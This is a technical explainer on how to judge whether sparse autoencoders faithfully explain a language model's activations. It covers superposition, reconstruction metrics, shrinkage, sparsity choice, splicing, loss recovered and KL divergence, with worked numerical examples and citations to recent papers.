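# How to Measure Whether a Sparse Autoencoder Explains a Language Model

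## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what could it mean for one to explain a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite a larger network's internal activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its outputs. It builds on earlier work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers rebuilt natural images from small sets of basis patterns. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million directions on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something the model represents, so that they can see which of these things the model is representing on a given input. It is hard to tell whether a trained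 SAE explains its model, because nobody knows beforehand what the right list would contain.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train it to lower its next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, averaged over a large body of text. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is about 0.69; at a probability of 0.05, it is about 3.

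Most of these models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position the model holds a vector of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. The layer's attention part brings in information from other positions, while its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at its own position:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

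This running sum is called the residual stream. This view of the transformer goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vector at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, as described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. It usually comes from the residual stream, though researchers also train SAEs on the outputs of attention or of an MLP.

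### Superposition

Reading an activation one number, or neuron, at a time works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature is a variable, such as "this text is in French", represented as a direction in activation space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, explains that a space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. With more features than that, some must overlap, so the value of one affects the reading of another.

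Features whose directions overlap can still be read correctly. For example, if three features in a plane have directions 120 degrees apart, any two directions have an inner product of −0.5. When one feature is active with value 1, projecting the activation onto each of the other two directions gives −0.5, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, sets both to zero. When two features are active with value 1, projecting onto each of their directions gives 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features are sparse, meaning that they seldom occur together.

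In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks and found features packed in shapes of this kind, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. They added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons responded to several features even though the network had enough neurons for all of them. They also note that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. Finding such directions is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

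### The equations

Let x be an activation with d numbers. The SAE has n units, called latents, with n much larger than d. An encoder computes a coefficient for every latent, and a decoder turns the coefficients back into a vector:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are learned offsets, z holds the n coefficients and x̂ is the reconstruction. Column i of D is the decoder direction of latent i, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Written out, x̂ is b plus the sum of each active latent's coefficient times its direction. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the SAE, over a large sample of activations, to lower

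loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, multiplied by λ, a number that the researcher chooses to trade accuracy against sparsity. This sum is a substitute for the number of active latents, whose average per token is the L0. A small change in a coefficient almost never changes that number, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and can't guide training.

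An SAE could lower the substitute penalty without changing its reconstruction by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening its decoder directions to match, so builders usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Even then, the penalty makes the coefficients of clearly active latents too small, a bias researchers call shrinkage.

SAEs can use several rules to choose which latents are active. ReLU keeps every latent whose pre-activation (the function's input) is positive. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the k largest and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets the sparsity in advance and the loss needs only its first term. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and passes values above it through unchanged. An SAE can be tested with a different rule from the one used in training. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) applies TopK at evaluation time to SAEs that may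 have been trained with another rule, so its scores are for that combination.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts the output of a component, usually an MLP, from that component's input. Its latents therefore stand in for the component's computation.

### An example by hand

Take a two-dimensional activation x = (2.7, 0.9), an offset b of zero, and three decoder directions of length 1:

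d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (0, 1)

Suppose that the encoder produces pre-activations of 2, 1 and −0.5. ReLU zeroes the last of these, and TopK with k = 2 would do the same, which leaves two active latents. The reconstruction is

x̂ = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

The remainder, x − x̂ = (0.1, 0.1), is the error term. Its squared length is 0.02, and with λ = 0.01 the sparsity penalty adds 0.03, for a loss of 0.05. A JumpReLU threshold of 1.5 on latent 2 would have set that latent to zero, giving a much worse reconstruction, (2, 0), with an error term of (0.7, 0.9).

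The sum 2.6·d₁ + 0.8·d₃ gives the same reconstruction, (2.6, 0.8), also with two active latents. The penalty is lower for the first version, whose coefficients add up to 3 rather than 3.4, but a researcher cannot tell from the vector which pair of directions the model combined to produce it. The example exaggerates the problem, since any two non-parallel directions in a plane can reach every point. With thousands of dimensions and a few dozen active latents, there is much less ambiguity, though some remains. Barez and colleagues point out that classical dictionary learning can recover the true directions when they are close enough to perpendicular, and that this condition probably does not hold in language models.

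### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers learn what part of a network does by changing it and letting the rest of the computation run. In an ablation, they set an internal value to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and observe the output. In activation patching, they replace the value with one the model computed on a different input. Suppose the input is "The capital of France is", and a researcher copies in an activation from a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the prediction moves from Paris towards Rome, the activation carried information about the country, and later layers used it.

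With M as a score for the output, such as the log-probability of "Paris", the effect of a patch is

effect = M(ordinary run) − M(run with the replaced value)

Ablation replaces an activation with zero or a mean. The choice matters because the model may never produce zero on its own, and later layers may respond to the unusual input as much as to the missing information.

The same operations apply to latents. To ablate latent 2 in the example, a researcher subtracts its contribution, (0.6, 0.8), from the original activation and runs the remaining layers on the result, (2.1, 0.1). Subtracting it from the reconstruction instead would give (2, 0), and the measured effect would then include the effect of removing the error term as well as the latent.

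### What "this SAE explains the model" can mean

Somebody who makes this statement may have any of the following in mind:

- The SAE reproduces the activations: x̂ is close to x.
- It preserves the outputs. When x̂ takes the place of x and the later layers run on it, an operation called splicing, the predictions stay nearly the same. This is behavioural faithfulness.
- Interventions on its latents have the effects that their descriptions predict.
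- The latents, and the connections between them, go through the same steps as the model's own computation. This is mechanistic faithfulness.
- Each latent matches a feature that the model uses.

None of these implies the next, though researchers often argue as if it did. A close reconstruction can still change the model's outputs, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. The error term in the example is (0.1, 0.1). If a later layer multiplies the sum of the two coordinates by 50, the error shifts its result by 10. If the layer uses only their difference, the error cancels. Explained variance, the usual measure of closeness, is the same in both cases. For this reason, Gao and colleagues also measure the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Others report this as loss recovered, which is the fraction of the increase in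 loss from deleting the activation that is avoided by splicing in the reconstruction instead.

Preserved outputs are evidence for the reconstruction as a whole, but not for any of its parts. The later layers receive a single vector, so how a researcher divides it up doesn't affect their output. Both versions of (2.6, 0.8) above give identical predictions when spliced in, but ablating latent 1 removes (2, 0) in the first version and (2.6, 0) in the second, and ablating latent 2 has an effect only in the first. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could place a latent at every point of the space. It would reconstruct perfectly, and so leave every prediction unchanged, but a researcher would learn nothing about structure from it.

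Only interventions can show what single latents do. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) train a simple classifier for each of several concepts, ablate the latents associated with one concept, and check whether that concept's classifier loses accuracy while the others keep theirs. Barez and colleagues ask for three properties in such tests: removing the latent removes the concept from the model's behaviour, activating it alone produces the behaviour, and little else changes.

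A latent can pass an intervention test and still misdescribe the mechanism. Pushing an activation along a direction shows that the model can respond to it, but not that the model ordinarily works that way. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in the residual stream that steers models towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues comment that the model may also encode refusal in other places and forms. In their survey, they also recount a warning from networks trained on the mathematics of groups, which were small enough for close mathematical study. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered the algorithm, Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and Wu and colleagues (2025) found both incomplete. An SAE at one layer of a language model is further limited because it describes a state that the computation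 passes through and leaves out the operations before and after. Transcoders are meant to describe the operations, but they too can produce the right outputs by a different method from the model's.

Even if the description follows the model's steps, its units may not match the model's features one to one. SAEs are prone to absorption. For example, a latent for "starts with S" does not activate on the token "short" because a separate latent for "short" has absorbed part of the S direction. The information about the first letter still reaches the later layers, and a researcher who follows both latents together may trace its use correctly, but no single latent corresponds to the feature "starts with S".

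Matching directions is not enough either. The usual test measures the cosine similarity between a known feature and the nearest decoder direction. But as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains, whether a latent activates on a given input depends on the encoder and the sparsity rule, which this test doesn't measure. A latent may therefore never activate when the feature is present, even if its decoder direction matches the feature exactly.

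### Faithful and readable are different things

People judge latents mostly by collecting the texts on which each one is most active, looking for what those texts have in common, and writing a label or having a language model write one. A latent is interpretable if it responds to one recognisable thing, but this does not show whether the model's later computation uses the latent.

Either property can occur without the other. The model's own neurons are perfectly faithful because they are the actual parts of the computation, but they are notoriously hard to read. A model may also rely on variables for which people have no word. Labels, meanwhile, can look more accurate than they are. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that responded to the ends of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly on an automated test because it covered every case in which the unit was active,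 although it also covered many in which the unit was inactive. The label is inaccurate even as a description of the unit's activity, leaving aside the unit's effects.

The distinction also matters for intervention tests, because a person chooses the concepts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on human ideas of what an SAE should have learned, which may not match the model's internal representations. An SAE could score badly because it is a poor SAE, or because the model divides the subject into different concepts than the people who wrote the test did.

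### Why everything rests on proxies

If we knew a model's true features, we could settle most of this by comparing them with the ones an SAE finds. Researchers can make that comparison in synthetic data, where they choose the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three common types of SAE captured 67 to 73 per cent of the variance of such data but recovered almost none of the directions used to generate it, though a TopK SAE found nearly all of them in one version of the experiment.

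Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE with, because developers specify only the training procedure and any features the model has emerge from training. There may not even be one correct list, because some representations appear to be curved or otherwise nonlinear, and two descriptions at different levels of detail might both be right. Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, which are computable scores that should improve as an SAE describes the model more accurately. These include reconstruction error, the loss of the spliced model, estimates of each latent's effect, and performance on benchmark tasks.

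The choice of proxy affects more than the individual measurement, because researchers use the scores to decide which SAE designs to develop further. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) argues that this process leads to real progress when the proxies rank SAEs reliably, so the proxies themselves need to be audited. A good proxy should track true quality wherever that is known, give nearly the same score when the evaluation is repeated, and separate better SAEs from worse ones. Synthetic models make the comparison with true quality possible. The paper's audit used artificial activations built as sparse sums from a known dictionary of about 16,000 features. SAEs assume that structure, so a proxy that works on such data could still mislead on a language model whose activations are built differently.

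## How much of an activation does the SAE reproduce?

The simplest proxies compare activations with the SAE's reconstructions of them. They take little compute because they don't require running the language model's later layers, and they measure the same error that the SAE's training reduces.

### The measures

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. In the two-dimensional example worked by hand earlier, the squared error was 0.02. Whether that is large depends on how much the activations vary, so researchers divide it by the error they would make by always predicting the mean activation, x̄:

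FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

explained variance = 1 − FVU

FVU stands for fraction of variance unexplained. If the average squared distance of the activations from their mean is 0.4, an average squared error of 0.02 gives an FVU of 0.05 and an explained variance of 0.95. An SAE that always outputs the mean has an explained variance of 0, and one with a larger error than that has a negative explained variance.

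Papers use different formulas. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) divides the variance of the error by the variance of the activation, Var(x − x̂)/Var(x). The two versions agree when the errors average to zero. But if the reconstruction is off by the same vector on every token, the second version still gives a perfect score.

Cosine similarity is the inner product of x and x̂ divided by the product of their lengths, so it compares only their directions. A reconstruction that points in the right direction but has half the right length has a cosine of 1, although its squared error is a quarter of the activation's squared length. One large coordinate can also dominate the result. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998 despite having opposite second coordinates.

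L0, the measure of sparsity, counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) points out that ReLU SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction.

### The sparsity-fidelity curve

An SAE can nearly always reconstruct better if it may use more latents, so neither its error nor its L0 means much without the other. Researchers therefore draw a sparsity-fidelity curve by fixing the dictionary size, training several SAEs with different sparsity settings, and plotting each one's error against its L0. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) does this for more than 400 combinations of layer, component and width in Google's Gemma 2 models. The bottom left of the plot is best, since few latents are active there and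 the error is small. One method is better than another by this standard if its curve is lower at every L0. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the L0 one wants.

The vertical axis can show different measures of fidelity. Lieberum and colleagues mainly use the rise in the language model's loss after splicing, with FVU as a secondary measure. The choice of measure can affect how much a higher L0 appears to help. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with target L0s of 80 and 160. Doubling L0 had only a limited effect on explained variance but generally improved the spliced model's predictions.

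### When one direction carries most of the variance

Suppose 99 per cent of the variance in some activations lies along one direction, and the model's output depends only on the other 1 per cent. An SAE that reproduces that direction exactly and drops the rest has an explained variance of 0.99 but loses everything that affects the output.

Real activations can be nearly this lopsided. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. They help the model create attention sinks, tokens on which attention settles regardless of their content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction, the first principal component. If w is that direction's share of the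 variance, the score splits into two parts:

FVU = w · (FVU along the direction) + (1 − w) · (FVU outside it)

SAEs reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first part is close to zero. The FVU outside that direction is then about 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU, or 100 times for w = 0.99. Delisle and Tan measured both on SAEs with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. In the table, "ordinary tokens" are those whose activations are at most ten times the median length.

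| Model | Share of variance along the main direction | Explained variance, all tokens | Explained variance, ordinary tokens | Explained variance outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 99.6% | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 99.1% | 87.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 98.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 95.6% | 82.6% | 80.2% |

The Qwen SAE is the best of the four by the usual score but the worst outside the main direction, where it misses about a third of the variance. Leaving out the extreme tokens hardly helps for this SAE, because the same direction also dominates the ordinary tokens.

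The model uses the dominant direction to direct attention, so a good SAE must reproduce it. But the activation along that direction is a single number per token, and the SAE's thousands of latents are supposed to describe everything else. In the standard SAEs for three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations were partly aligned with the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan therefore removed the direction before training and added it back to the output. This reduced the error outside that direction by 34 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent on the other models they tested.

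The two scores can also rank methods differently. Whitening rescales activations so that their variance is more nearly equal across directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, training on whitened activations cut the error outside the main direction by 39 per cent but multiplied the total error by 2.4. Explained variance fell from 99.96 to 99.90 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have rejected the change.

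The size of the problem varies widely among public SAE releases. Delisle and Tan report a median ratio between the two FVUs of 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, so their published scores are about right in this respect. For Gemma Scope 2 the ratio is 2.1. For the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven models with 50 or 100 active latents per token, it is almost 99 with the extreme tokens included and about 1.03 without them. The Qwen Team had removed those tokens from the training data.

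### Which tokens count

Explained variance pools all tokens before dividing, so tokens far from the mean have the most influence. Take two tokens whose squared distances from the mean are 100 and 1, and suppose that the SAE makes a squared error of 1 on each:

pooled: 1 − (1 + 1)/(100 + 1) = 98.0%

averaged per token: ½ · [(1 − 1/100) + (1 − 1/1)] = 49.5%

The SAE does no better than the mean on the second token, but this barely affects the pooled score. Averaging per-token scores has a different problem, because a token very close to the mean has a tiny denominator and can pull the average far below zero by itself. Gao and colleagues reduce the imbalance between tokens by scaling every activation to length 1 before they train the SAE and compute its error.

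Delisle and Tan found effects as large as the example's in public SAEs. A Qwen-Scope SAE at layer 30 explains 76 per cent of the variance on ordinary tokens. Including the 0.8 per cent of tokens with extreme activations raises the score to 94 per cent, although the SAE reconstructs the ordinary tokens no better. Extreme tokens can also make a score much worse. When Delisle and Tan trained an SAE for GPT-2 without extreme tokens, it explained 90.7 per cent of the variance on ordinary tokens, but its error on all tokens was 3.5 times the error from predicting the mean.

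The share of variance explained also depends on the length of the test passages. One public SAE for Pythia-160M explains 97.6 per cent of the variance when the test text is split into pieces of 128 tokens, and 88.1 per cent when it is split into pieces of 2,049. Splitting the text into shorter pieces produces more first tokens, but this accounts for only part of the gap, because the SAE still explains 96 per cent when the first token of each short piece is left out. Outside the main direction, the SAE explains 81 to 82 per cent at both lengths.

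Explained variance also depends on the subject of the text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on medical questions and answers, and these explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope's at every L0. An explained variance therefore describes an SAE on a particular body of text, under a particular rule for which tokens to include. Without these details, readers can't tell whether an SAE with a published figure of 95 per cent reproduces activations better than one with 85 per cent.

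### Shrinkage

An SAE trained with an L1 penalty, the λ‖z‖₁ term in the loss, reconstructs less well than its dictionary allows. Consider a single latent whose direction has length 1, and an activation that is exactly a times that direction. The SAE's loss for a coefficient z is

(a − z)² + λz

and the lowest point is at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With a = 1 and λ = 1, the example that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use, the SAE reconstructs ½ although it could have reconstructed 1 with the same latent. Because the amount subtracted is fixed, weak values suffer most. At λ = 0.2, a value of 2 becomes 1.9, a loss of 5 per cent, while a value of 0.2 becomes 0.1 and loses half.

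Short reconstructions are not proof of shrinkage. An SAE that makes errors but has no bias in scale still gives reconstructions with a smaller average squared length than the activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead work out the number γ by which one should divide the reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the activations:

γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of x̂ · x

An SAE without shrinkage has γ = 1, and the one-latent example has γ = ½. On a one-layer language model, γ fell further below 1 as λ increased. A gated SAE, however, had γ close to 1. One part of its encoder determines which latents are active and another sets their values, and the penalty applies only to the first part.

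Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the values of an ordinary ReLU SAE back up by freezing its directions and training only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated SAE, so the penalty must also have led to worse directions. TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage because they have no such penalty. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs avoid it by penalising the number of active latents directly, with an approximate gradient to train the thresholds.

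### Comparing SAEs of different widths

Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token has an L0 of 1 and no error, the best possible position on the sparsity-fidelity plot. A small SAE can approach this result on points spread evenly around a circle. With eight evenly spaced directions and one active latent, it picks the direction nearest each point and explains 95 per cent of the variance. With 32 directions, it explains 99.7 per cent. These directions are arbitrary, because no direction on the circle is special and a rotated set would work just as well. The number of directions needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so real SAEs, which work in thousands of dimensions, are far from this limit, but every increase in width brings them somewhat closer.

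Gao and colleagues conclude that comparing the error of SAEs with different widths isn't fair. Picking one latent out of 131,072 takes 17 bits, and picking one out of 16.8 million takes 24, so each active latent in the wider SAE can carry more information. They fitted a formula for the error on GPT-4 activations as a function of width and L0. It gives a normalised error of about 0.34 for 131,072 latents with 128 active, and about 0.30 for 16.8 million latents with only 32 active. The wider SAE has both lower error and lower L0, but this alone isn't evidence that it has found better units. When L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial at any width.

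Comparisons between methods are most informative at equal width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave their ReLU SAEs 50 per cent more latents than their gated SAEs, to offset the extra compute needed to train the gated ones. The gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents for the same fidelity at many of the places tested. The extra latents favoured the ReLU SAEs, so this result is stronger than it would have been at equal width.

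### Choosing the wrong L0

Sparser SAEs are easier to read and denser ones are more accurate, but the curve does not show which L0 is best. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the correct L0 is the number of features the model uses on a typical token, and that SAEs trained with a lower L0 learn the wrong directions.

One experiment used artificial activations built from 50 perpendicular features. On average, 11 were active at once, and some pairs tended to occur together while others tended to exclude each other. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 found all 50 features. With an L0 of 18, the SAE found many of them but mixed others, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The SAE with an L0 of 5 still had a lower MSE (2.73) than an SAE with the 50 correct directions limited to the same L0 (4.88), so choosing between these two by reconstruction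 error would favor the incorrect one.

This happens because an SAE that may use only a few latents per token can reduce its error by making each latent cover several features. Suppose that two perpendicular features are both active with value 1 and the SAE may use one latent. If the latent points along the first feature, the squared error is 1. If it leans 20 degrees towards the second, the error falls to 0.36. The lean adds 0.12 to the error on tokens where only the first feature is active, so it lowers the total error unless those tokens are more than about five times as common as tokens with both. When two features rarely occur together, the latent for one gains a negative component of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. In one smaller experiment, they started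 the SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2, and its latents became mixtures of features.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, because latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that read a few latents also did best at an L0 near 200 across more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including half of Qwen-Scope's, and the other half of Qwen-Scope's have an L0 of exactly 100.

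That isn't enough to call those SAEs wrong, because the figure of 200 comes from two small models at particular layers. On one Gemma layer, the cosine was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, not to find the best one. There may be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents appeared to have become purer and others more mixed, as if the setting were too low for the first group and too high for the second. The experiment with known features does show that, below the true L0, better reconstruction can come from worse latents. A new method that lowers the sparsity-fidelity curve at an L0 of 30 or 50 may therefore have found better directions or just mixed features more efficiently, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

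## Does the model still predict well when it runs on the reconstruction?

Researchers also run the model with the reconstructions in place of the original activations and check its predictions, because explained variance doesn't show whether reconstruction errors affect the later layers.

### Splicing, step by step

To test an SAE at layer 12, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on a passage as usual up to layer 12, which gives an activation x at every token position.
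2. Pass each x through the SAE to get its reconstruction x̂.
3. Put x̂ in place of x at every position, which discards the error term.
4. Run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged and read off the next-token probabilities.
5. Compare these with the probabilities from an ordinary run on the same passage.

Later attention layers read from earlier positions, so each prediction depends on the reconstructions of all the tokens before it. An error in reconstructing one token can worsen a prediction several tokens later.

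The simplest comparison uses the average next-token loss, L:

loss increase = L(spliced) − L(original)

Papers also call this the splice cost or delta loss. It is measured in nats when the loss uses natural logarithms. The exponential of the model's loss in nats is its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it has for the next token. If splicing raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3 nats, the perplexity rises by 35 per cent, from 20.1 to 27.1.

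A smaller reconstruction error usually means a smaller increase in the language model's loss. Gao and colleagues found that the two follow a power law when only the width of the SAE changes. The relation is less reliable in other comparisons. At the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs led to a lower loss than SAEs with other activation functions, and the power law did not always hold when they changed k after training.

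Lieberum and colleagues found another mismatch when they applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version. The loss increase was almost as small as with SAEs trained on the tuned model itself, but the gap in explained variance was larger. They speculate that tuning adds some chat-specific features that contribute to the variance but hardly affect next-token predictions.

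Splicing can also reveal improvements when explained variance is already close to its maximum. When Delisle and Tan trained without the dominant direction, they also reduced the loss increase, by up to 44 per cent in the models where that direction carries nearly all the variance.

### Loss recovered depends on the baseline

A loss increase of 0.3 nats is hard to judge by itself, so many papers divide it by the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

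loss recovered = 1 − [L(spliced) − L(original)] / [L(ablated) − L(original)]

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use zero ablation as the baseline, so an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0 per cent and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100 per cent.

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the spliced loss 3.3. Setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 11.0, and setting it to its mean gives 7.0. The same SAE then has two scores:

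against zero: 1 − 0.3/8.0 = 96.25%

against the mean: 1 − 0.3/4.0 = 92.5%

Neither baseline gives the later layers any information about the passage, so the difference between 11.0 and 7.0 comes only from how those layers respond to zeros rather than the mean, and doesn't depend on the SAE. Guessing uniformly among 60,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11.0. Almost any reconstruction of the residual stream will do much better than that, so, as Gao and colleagues warn, even one that explains the behaviour very poorly can score highly.

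Conversely, loss recovered can make a reconstruction look worse than it is when deletion does little harm. Suppose deleting the output of one MLP raises the loss from 3.0 to only 3.1, and splicing in its reconstruction gives a loss of 3.02. Loss recovered is 80 per cent, much lower than 96.25 per cent, but the loss increase is one-fifteenth as large and perplexity rises by only 2 per cent. The score is also much noisier, because an error of 0.01 in the measured spliced loss changes it by 10 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 points when the denominator is 8.0.

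Loss recovered and loss increase always rank two SAEs the same way if both are tested at the same place in the same model on the same text, because the denominator of loss recovered is then the same for both. Loss recovered could only add information when comparing SAEs across places or models, but in those comparisons a difference in score may come entirely from the denominator. If a paper reports all three losses, readers can calculate either measure.

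Researchers in 2026 use different measures. He and colleagues evaluate their Qwen3 SAEs by the loss increase and explained variance, and Delisle and Tan also use the plain loss increase. Zero ablation remains common elsewhere. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included it in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of SAE benchmarks, though they consider a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) applies the same formula to a model trained on the board game Othello.

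### Converting the loss into compute

Gao and colleagues instead proposed measuring the loss increase by the pretraining compute needed to train a model with the same loss as the spliced model. When they spliced their SAE of 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss by the zero-ablation formula.

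The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 10 per cent, for example, a model with a loss of 3.0 would have had a loss of 3.33 with a tenth of the compute. The spliced loss of 3.3 in the earlier example would then correspond to about 12 per cent of the compute, even though the same SAE scores 96.25 per cent on the other scale.

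The GPT-4 figure describes one SAE from 2024 and isn't a limit on what later SAEs can do. Few researchers could repeat the calculation, because it requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, which Gao and colleagues had for GPT-4. The figure also compares models only by their loss. A spliced model and a smaller model with equal losses may make quite different mistakes, since the spliced model is missing whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, while the smaller model never learned some things in the first place.

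### Predictions can change while the loss stays the same

The loss uses only the probability of the token that came next in the text. Suppose there are three possible tokens and the first is correct:

original: (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)

spliced: (0.5, 0.1, 0.4)

Both models have a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so the loss increase is zero. But the spliced model has swapped the second and third choices. KL divergence takes the whole distribution into account. With p for the original probabilities and q for the spliced ones,

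KL = Σ p · ln(p/q) = 0.5·ln 1 + 0.4·ln 4 + 0.1·ln ¼ = 0.416 nats

Changes in the loss on different tokens can cancel. If splicing doubles the probability of the right token in one place and halves it in another, the average loss stays the same. This can't happen with KL, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

KL is the increase in loss that would be expected if the next token were drawn from the original model's own probabilities. Real text doesn't follow those probabilities exactly, so the two measures can differ. For example, an overconfident model might give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens that are equally common, for an average loss of 1.20. If splicing changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.71 because the new probabilities are closer to the true frequencies, but the KL is 0.23 because they differ from the original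 model's.

Something similar may happen in image models. *Prisma* (2025), which presents a toolkit for interpreting vision models, reports that splicing SAEs into some layers of CLIP and DINO lowered the loss below the original model's. For one set of CLIP SAEs, the improvement was larger in later layers. The paper suggests that the SAEs may remove noise. When the loss falls below the original model's, the formula gives a loss recovered above 100 per cent, even though an SAE cannot be more than perfectly faithful.

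KL is arguably too strict. A researcher who wants to know how a model arrives at the right answer may not need to explain how it divides the remaining probability among wrong ones, and some of that division may be an accident of training. However, KL already gives very unlikely tokens little weight. If splicing lowers a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001, for example, this adds only about 0.002 nats.

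However, a token often counts as "wrong" only because the writer chose a different word. After "She poured herself a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" make sense, and a model that swaps their probabilities has probably used the context differently. Mistakes are also part of a model's behaviour, and a researcher studying false statements needs to explain them. The loss may be enough to show how well the spliced model performs, but showing that it behaves like the original requires KL or another comparison of the full predictions. Some researchers also train SAEs to lower the KL directly.

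### Where the SAE goes matters

In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing in residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the loss more than splicing in MLP or attention SAEs, although all three left roughly the same fraction of variance unexplained. They suggest that losing the same fraction matters more in the residual stream because it carries all communication from earlier to later layers, while a single MLP's output is only a small part of that stream.

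A small increase in loss is weaker evidence of a good reconstruction for an MLP SAE than for a residual-stream SAE, because it is partly due to the MLP SAE's position. Later layers still receive everything the other components wrote to the residual stream. The MLP SAE's error can also be small relative to the residual stream. If an MLP's output has a tenth of the residual stream's variance, and each SAE leaves 20 per cent of its input's variance unexplained, the MLP SAE's error equals 2 per cent of the residual stream's variance, compared with 20 per cent for the residual-stream SAE.

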